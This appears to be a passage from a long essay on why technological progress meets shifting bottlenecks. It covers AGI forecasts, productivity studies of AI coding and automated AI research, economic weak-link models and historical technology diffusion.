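| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration by a general model |

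A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to understand, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large set of these in 2023, and models trained specially for the task had already passed 90%. GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, where about 600 was required. But companies now train models on much of the public internet, so hardly anyone outside them can check how many SAT exams a model has seen. A condition on that number made more sense in 2020, when a researcher could list what had gone into a model.

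The 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for AI because the player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. Specialised programs have explored the whole game, but only after billions of frames of play, whereas 100 hours of play is about 22 million frames. A model that can work out the games in ARC-AGI-3 might well explore it all in that time. Companies gain little from proving this, so the criterion could stay open even if a model could meet it.

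*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the conversation test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. Jones and Bergen's interrogators tried to do this, but they were less expert than the judges a Loebner contest might choose. The contest has not run since 2019, so people have to guess what its judges would have accepted.

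A system could also meet the question's criteria without being general in any interesting sense. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* points out that a developer could train one large model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. That model would be a single system and could explain its answers.

While models were passing benchmark after benchmark, forecasters moved their median date for this milestone later:

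| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

A user called Anthony wrote the question in 2020. The first date comes from an early copy of its Metaculus page, and the June 2026 one from Metaculus's list of questions. Users can post reasons for a change, but these are not much help. In October 2025, the most popular reason was a war over Taiwan.

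Waiting alone could explain the whole delay. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the milestone would come by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. The milestone had not come by then, so if nothing else had changed, the new median would be the date that splits the remaining 64% in half. The old forecast reached that point, 68%, around the middle of 2029. The actual median was about ten months earlier. The calculation is rough, and some of the forecasters will have changed, but it suggests that they had become slightly more optimistic about the months ahead.

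Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for the same site's harder question, about a fully general AI system, moved from June 2033 to October 2032, while the date for the weak version moved later by ten months. These opposite shifts would be odd unless part of the delay came from the peculiar terms of the weaker question.

### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

AI researchers have long complained that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine does something new. Second Thoughts replies that hardly anyone knew shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge would be enough to do well on the Advanced Placement biology exam until GPT-4 did so.

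Chess also turned out to need less than people had thought, but critics can say this after any success, so the claim needs checking. If a test was a poor proxy, the machine should be unable to do something that nearly every person who passes the test can do. Deep Blue, for example, could not have explained the rules of chess to a child. A critic who can't name such an ability and only asks for a harder test is raising the standard because the machine met it. The objection is also more credible if it predates the result. Long before GPT-4.5, philosophers were saying that Turing's test might be too easy because people are easily fooled.

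The mathematics olympiad turned out to be a better proxy than chess. In July 2025 a critic could reasonably have objected that contest problems are short and unlike research, and that nearly all of Epoch's new Tier 4 problems were still beyond any model. That objection no longer held 14 months later.

Second Thoughts made a similarly specific claim in 2023. It argued that the tests language models were passing consisted entirely of tasks that a qualified person could finish in a few minutes, and that a new employee could do without knowing anything about the organisation. The first part was accurate for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, but it no longer describes the best models. METR's results provide much less evidence about the second part, because the people it times are also new to the code they work on.

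## AI-written software and AI research: the limit moves to review, judgement and computing power

Programmers were among the first workers to adopt generative AI widely, and the companies that build AI models use them to write their own software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google put its figure at 75% in 2026. Many software companies outside the leading AI developers have reported much less. Microsoft's chief executive, for example, said about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

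These shares depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's 80% covers code that went into production, while its leaders have given figures of 90% or more that include scripts and experiments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said AI was writing 90% of the code on many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams and that the average across the company was about 50%.

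The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity, even when it is measured accurately. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, its programmers may be producing five times as much code as before, or the same amount while typing a fifth as much. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined contributions to the code-sharing website GitHub. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

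### Developers who thought they were faster

Developers' own impressions can be misleading too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

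The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The setting also made it hard for AI to help, because these developers already knew their projects very well. Someone new to the code might have gained more from the same tools.

METR (2026) later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

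The follow-up also lost some of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, because many developers now refused to work without AI, even for an experiment (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). More data of the same kind would not fix this problem. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals don't show that AI sped developers up, since the developers it slowed down in 2025 also liked the tools.

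In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable then. The trial found a slowdown at about that time, although with different people. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. At Anthropic, the median of 130 research employees estimated in March 2026 that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

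### Twice as many pull requests and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains in a 28-month study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that other developers can check before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests.

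The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the firm reached its target in the tenth month. He et al. attribute only part of the rise to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods give an average gain of only 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support, although He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

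The gain grew with use. Developers made about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and nearly 100% more after about nine months. The gain was also much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the firm had started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, a rise that could have been due to chance. That fits METR's trial, which used only mature projects.

The developers seem to have produced more, rather than splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features rose along with the total number of pull requests. But the company was especially well suited to AI, with unlimited tools and many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

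Someone still had to check the code. The firm's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The firm coped mostly by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
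| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

When people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer to approve them than other changes by the same developer.

So far the firm has no clear sign of worse software. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. These checks would miss a fault that takes a year to appear, or code that nobody can understand when it needs changing. Some human review may have been unnecessary, or the firm may be putting off problems. Open-source developers take similar risks. *On Autopilot?*, a study of human and AI teamwork in open source (2026), found that most pull requests written by a person with AI had no explicit review before someone closed them.

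### Between the code and the user

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain past the review stage. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for users of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside a programmer, and of agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software that its developers package for use.

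| Measure | Level with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The biggest drop, from 17.3 to 3.9, comes before anyone reviews the code. It may mostly reflect that lines of code are a poor measure, because AI can write a long program where a person would write a short one. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 is better evidence of a human bottleneck, because somebody has to check that the changes work together, decide what belongs in the next version and publish it. The number of releases could understate the gain, however, since each release may contain more improvements than it used to.

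Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. A low elasticity means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If *x* is the amount of AI-assisted work coming into a stage, relative to its old level, and human effort stays the same, then the output of the stage is

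output = (*a* × *x*^(−3) + 1 − *a*)^(−1/3)

where *a* is the weight on the incoming work. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, because (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With equal weights (*a* = 0.5), doubling the incoming work raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which turns both exponents into −1. With equal weights, it would allow output to double. This limit is higher because the law assumes that a worker who saves time on one step can spend it on the next. A programmer who saves an hour of typing can spend it reviewing code, so an organisation may be able to raise the limit by moving people to the later stages.

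Released software still has to find users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, although hardly at all in one marketplace. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and more apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps were not very good or people need longer to discover them, but the data cannot show which.

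App store figures also leave out the software that companies write for themselves. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so without AI it would probably never have been done.

### What the companies call automated research

An AI company that writes software faster might also build better AI faster. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation, though this measures how long they ran, not how much they achieved. Over the previous six months,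 people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published success rates for agents working without such help. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

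These rates look low beside the 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours that METR found for one leading model. OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half of four-hour tasks. The two measures use different models and tasks, but a forecaster who assumed that a 16-hour horizon meant two days of dependable work would have been far too optimistic.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

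OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, so this is a rough estimate, but it is within the range in METR's survey. The answers also suggest that losing 30% of a team's computing power would set it back about as much as losing 40% of its people.

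An effect on the models themselves is harder to see. OpenAI's agents did about 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of an index that Epoch AI uses to track AI capabilities. Epoch's figure for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference is small, but most of the period came before the surge in agent use, and new models take months to develop, so the next year of data will be a better test.

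### Engineering without the research

Anthropic's measures focus on how open-ended a task is. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each attempt succeeded, which is a reason for some caution.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

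That project had a score to improve, but much research does not. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on problems without a score. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the answers could not be in their training data. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

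Two papers are a very small sample, and better models have come out since. But the test was demanding and realistic, because the judges had worked on the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues designed it partly because reviewers at AI conferences are overworked and inconsistent, so an AI-written paper could be accepted without being good.

### A research project in 100 days

Amdahl's law shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 45 spent on coding, 35 on running experiments and 20 on judgement, which means choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps do not overlap.

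| What changes | Coding | Experiments | Judgement | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 4.5 | 35 | 20 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| Also judgement 5 times faster | 4.5 | 35 | 4 | 43.5 | 2.3 |
| Coding 10 times faster, half as many experiments | 4.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 42 | 2.4 |
| Coding and judgement take no time | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 2.9 |

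The third and fourth rows suggest that better judgement helps more than faster judgement. If a researcher takes just as long to think but needs only half as many experiments, the project finishes slightly sooner than if an AI makes the researcher's original choices five times as fast. Halving the experiments also frees half of the computing time for another project. Agents that write code cheaply but choose experiments badly could fill a company's computers with useless runs.

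A researcher can start a second project while the first is running. Gustafson's scientists got round Amdahl's limit in a similar way, by giving a larger machine more to do. But a company's projects all share the same chips. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, after it had also acquired much more computing power. When new security rules that month cut the chips allocated to training experiments on its most powerful models by 59% in a week, other experiments took up about 85% of the freed chips. The company evidently had plenty of other uses for them, and it expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

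### Could AI remove the next bottleneck too?

People who expect AI research to accelerate sharply can reasonably reply that review and judgement are also tasks that AI may learn to do. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, which now has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. The checks are useful because human engineers had missed those bugs. But they would not have caught the other two thirds, so they don't yet justify ending human review.

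The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but these moments were picked because they left room for improvement. On 127 others, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. To replace the researcher, a model would also need to recognise when the researcher was right.

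Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research without brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is probably true of much of the work. On a standard test of making a small training program run faster, Claude's speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. If more of AI research turns out to be like this, judgement will be a smaller obstacle than the two NeurIPS papers suggest.

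Even then, AI would not necessarily improve itself faster and faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems speeding up progress in AI without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Many technologies help to improve themselves without meeting this definition. Computers, for example, have helped engineers design better computers for decades. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI has long had feedback loops too, and they work out the condition under which its progress would become self-sustaining.

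Suppose that making AI 1% better speeds up research by *e*% but makes the next 1% improvement *h*% harder to find. In this simple model, progress accelerates on its own only if *e* is larger than *h*. In the 100-day project, making coding ten times faster cuts the total to 59.5 days, of which coding takes only 4.5. If better AI then sped up coding proportionally but helped with nothing else, *e* would be less than 0.08 and would keep falling as coding improved. AI can raise *e* again by taking over judgement or by making experiments cheaper.

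Progress can still speed up when this condition fails, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people. Meeting the condition may take more than automating all the human work. In the example, a company that automated all of it, but could not get more chips or run its experiments with less computing power, would still need 35 days for each project.

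## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the pattern recurs

Making one step of a process far faster can leave people waiting for another. This happened in an eighteenth-century town that had plenty of yarn but too few weavers, and it happens in a research project that still needs 35 days of experiments after machines have taken over all the human work. The table compares the eight cases on this and a few other points. It has ten rows because two of the cases were pairs of technologies, and some of the dates are judgement calls.

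| Technology | First demonstration | First useful version | Wide use | Constraints, in rough order | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | 1780s | 1802 | 1832 (over half of British cotton cloth) | Yarn, a working loom, its cost against weavers' pay | Cartwright invested too early |
| Powered flight | 1903 | 1905 | 1914 in war, 1950s for travel | Control, engine, range | Too late |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 | A few governments | A suitable element, then enough of it | Too late |
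| Electric motors in factories | 1881 (power stations) | About 1883 | About 1919 (half of factory power) | Price of power, old buildings, experienced designers | Right direction, too early |
| Solar panels | 1954 | 1958, on a satellite | 2020s (8% of electricity in 2025) | Cell cost, silicon, grid and storage | Too late |
| Computer chips | 1958 | Early 1960s, in missiles and spacecraft | From the 1970s | Transistor size, then heat | Right on transistor counts, wrong on clock speeds |
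| Driverless cars | 2005 | 2020 | Not yet | Following a road, traffic, rare events, running a fleet | Too early |
| Software that reads scans | 2010s | 2021–22, in breast screening | Narrow tools, with a doctor | Accuracy, breadth, clinical trials, payment rules | About right for mammograms, too early for jobs |
| AI tests | Chess 1997, mathematics olympiad 2025 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Strength on the test, then abilities it did not measure | Chess too early, mathematics too late |
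| AI-written software | About 2021 | 2022, as autocomplete | Mid-2020s | Writing code, review, release, computing power | Too early on time saved, too late on revenue |

The most consistent feature is that, in every row, the problem people worked on first was different from the one that held them up later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone can list several obstacles for almost any technology and put them in order afterwards.

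Poor first versions are common too, as with Cartwright's looms, the Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 and the vehicles in the 2005 desert race. The clearest exceptions are the bomb, electric motors and the breast-screening software, which all fitted into systems that already existed. A modified bomber could carry the bomb, the motor turned the old line shaft, and the software took over readings that Swedish clinics were already paying for. An existing system isn't always enough, though. Driverless cars already had roads and potential passengers, but it still took 15 years to get from the desert race to a public service.

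The cases differ most in how long deployment took. Power looms took nearly 50 years from Cartwright's first attempts to producing half of British cotton cloth. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in factories to supplying half of factory power, and solar panels took about 70 years to supply 8% of the world's electricity. Programmers took up AI within about five years, and the bomb was deployed with almost no lag.

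People who were building or promoting a technology tended to predict it too early, while those who were watching or modelling it tended to predict it too late. Simon and Newell, the car companies and Hinton were in the first group, and Newcomb, the energy modellers and the superforecasters were in the second. There are exceptions, such as Wilbur Wright, who was too pessimistic in 1901 about the aircraft he was building. Forecasters were also often too late about whether something could work and too early about how soon it would spread, but this pattern fits the cases less well. It doesn't explain why Simon and Newell were too early on chess or why energy modellers were too late on the spread of solar panels.

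### How long technologies take to reach a country

Economists have estimated the lag between invention and adoption for many more technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

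This adoption lag is the time from an invention to its arrival in a country, so it leaves out most of the deployment lag that follows. For many countries nobody recorded the date of arrival, and the economists infer it from how use grew afterwards. In simplified form, they assume that

ln(use) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *T* − *D*)

where *t* is the year, *T* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose use is still climbing steeply probably started recently. The constant *a* reflects how intensively a country uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) also separates the two, because a country can get a technology early and still use little of it.

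Fink and colleagues' averages include these:

| Technology | Dated from | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened over time. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology is invented, so a technology invented a century after another reaches countries in about a third of the time. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* similarly found that differences between countries shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier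 ones. Individual technologies vary around this trend, though. Solar power, for example, took longer to arrive than electricity had.

The newest figures probably exaggerate the change. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country in them could have a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still have no network cannot raise the average. The only post-1990 technologies in the sample are three generations of mobile network, and a company can often build a new generation on the masts of the last one. The data for these networks also include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Personal computers are better evidence because late-adopting countries had decades to adopt them and appear in the data, and nearly all the estimated lags for computers are still under 20 years.

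The method is also rough. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of their country–technology pairs because the estimates were imprecise or implausible. Some estimates dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention.

Getting technologies sooner has not reliably led countries to use them more fully. Developing economies use these technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for the newer ones. The American experience with electric motors suggests that full use can take decades even in a rich country that gets a technology immediately.

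### Weak links

One explanation for the moving obstacle is weak links, scarce inputs that hold output down because others cannot easily replace them. Suppose output *Y* depends equally on two inputs:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*z*)

Both inputs start at 1, so *Y* is 1. Raising *x* to 10 lifts *Y* only to 1.82, and no increase in *x* alone can take it past 2. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, *Y* would be their simple average, and raising *x* to 10 would lift it to 5.5.

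How much each improvement raises output depends heavily on which comes first. If *z* later rises to 10 as well, *Y* goes from 1.82 to 10. Both inventions were tenfold improvements, but the first multiplied output by 1.82 and the second by 5.5. The same mechanism can therefore produce a long disappointment and then a sudden success. For example, better engines did nothing for piloted flight until the Wrights learned to control a glider.

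In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to the whole economy. They started from William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, take up a larger share. Economic growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, yet the economy grows at a steady rate and workers still get about two-thirds of its income, because their few tasks are essential and scarce.

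If machines take over every task, growth instead keeps accelerating, and if research is fully automated too, the model reaches infinite income at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so the model must fail at some point. Aghion and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including tasks that nobody manages to automate and limits on how fast anyone can find new ideas.

Charles Jones has since tried to measure the effect of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. In this account, better machines raise productivity mostly when people also give them new tasks.

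The estimate depends on a list of the tasks machines had taken over in each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this measurement heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

They also worked out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

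(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.5 in the formula with *x* and *z*.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinitely good software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work (one third) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which gives gains of less than 1% for software and just under 20% for cognitive work. These gains are small partly because the calculation doesn't include workers moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

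Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this in a model of a laboratory that can move its budget. If machines take over the tasks that account for a third of its spending and become infinitely good at them, research goes 2.25 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 times in the equivalent row of the table. The whole difference comes from spending the money saved on work that machines can't do. In a national economy, the same adjustment would mean office workers retraining as nurses and electricians, so the speedup would probably be between the two figures, and closer to the higher one after a decade or two than after a year.

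His results also show how much the last tasks matter. If infinitely good machines also took over 25% of the tasks that human researchers do now, progress could be at most 4 times as fast as it is today, compared with 225 times if they took over 90%.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for the economy differ just as widely. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links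 and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it assumes automation will happen earlier than Charles Jones is willing to consider. Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about the elasticity and about when machines will be able to do the last tasks, and history gives little information about either.

The weak-link explanation fits cotton, factory electrification and AI-written code well, and it also fits computers. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop machine now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, since an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single essential link.

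The explanation has two gaps. It does not identify the weak link in advance, which a forecaster needs, although Rosenberg's idea of focusing devices suggests that people will concentrate on the link once it causes problems. It also treats the list of necessary tasks as fixed, but the engineers who replaced direct current with alternating current built a system without the weak link in Edison's, more than they strengthened that link.

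### Stepping stones that don't resemble the goal

A second explanation concerns how people search for inventions. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the useful steps towards a distant goal often look nothing like it, so people who head straight for the goal will pass over the steps they need.

Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked the most interesting images from a set, and a program produced mutated offspring from them. Other visitors could continue from any published picture. Stanley found a car among the descendants of an alien face, whose eyes had turned into wheels, though nobody who wanted a car would have started by breeding alien faces.

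In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley used the same breeding program to try to recreate some of these pictures, having it select whichever offspring looked most like the target. It failed to reproduce them, although visitors had bred the originals without aiming for them. Lehman and Stanley had a similar result with simulated robots in a maze. In 3 of 40 runs, selecting robots for getting close to the exit produced one that could solve the maze. Selecting them for ending up somewhere new did so in 39 of 40. Lehman and Stanley had built this maze with dead ends close to the exit, so the result shows that aiming at a goal can backfire, but not how often it does.

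The economist Brian Arthur makes a related argument that every new technology combines existing ones, so what people can invent next depends on what already exists. He and Wolfgang Polak tested this with a program that combined simple logic circuits at random and kept any combination that met one of a list of needs. It eventually produced complicated circuits, but only by first producing simpler ones that were useful in their own right. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of components. Ten components make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Most of these pairs will be useless, but this growth helps explain why a field can speed up unexpectedly after a new component arrives.

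The cases offer some support for this. Engineers developed graphics chips largely for video games, and researchers later trained neural networks on them. Someone in 1990 listing the milestones toward a machine that could hold a conversation would probably not have included better video games. Satellites were a similar stepping stone for solar cells.

On the other hand, the Wrights worked directly toward flight, and the Manhattan Project's scientists worked directly toward a bomb. Stanley and Lehman accept that pursuing a goal directly works when the remaining steps are within reach, and by 1942 physicists understood most of the science they needed. Their theory is about distant goals, which makes it hard to test against history, because any goal that people reached directly can be counted afterwards as a near one. Breeding pictures is also much cheaper than building machines. An inventor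 usually has to find someone who will pay for each step, so even a short path may go unexplored if its steps are useless on their own. Stepping stones are a good reason to expect gaps in a list of milestones, but they don't indicate whether the last milestone will come early or late.

### Hindsight

Perhaps progress was always uneven, and people are surprised only because they learned a simplified version of the past. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had read that a particular outcome happened thought it had been more likely than others did, even when the outcome they were given was false, and they were largely unaware that reading it had influenced them.

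It is easy to make the same mistake when reading histories of technology. Because we know that weavers ended up with both the flying shuttle and the spinning jenny, we naturally suppose that one led to the other. In hindsight, people can also oversimplify what sceptics said, as they seem to have done with Lord Kelvin's remarks on flight.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history than on knowledge of the technology. It traces one such belief back to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the origin of life, the first brains capable of abstract thought and the arrival of human technology on a single accelerating curve,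 which he extended to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Kurzweil selected those points knowing that they had led to people like himself. Including the mass extinctions and abandoned technologies would have made the curve much less impressive.

Hindsight can explain why uneven progress keeps surprising people, but not why progress is uneven. The price trends did well in hindcasts, which use only data from before the outcomes they predict, so hindsight doesn't discredit every trend fitted to past data.

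### Many routes to the same place

Weak links and missing stepping stones can both make a distant technology seem hopeless. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern lists several ways around a difficult step, including finding a substitute, using brute force, and redefining the problem so that the step is no longer necessary. For example, the Wrights did not need to fly the way a bird does, so a proof that their method could never achieve this would not have mattered.

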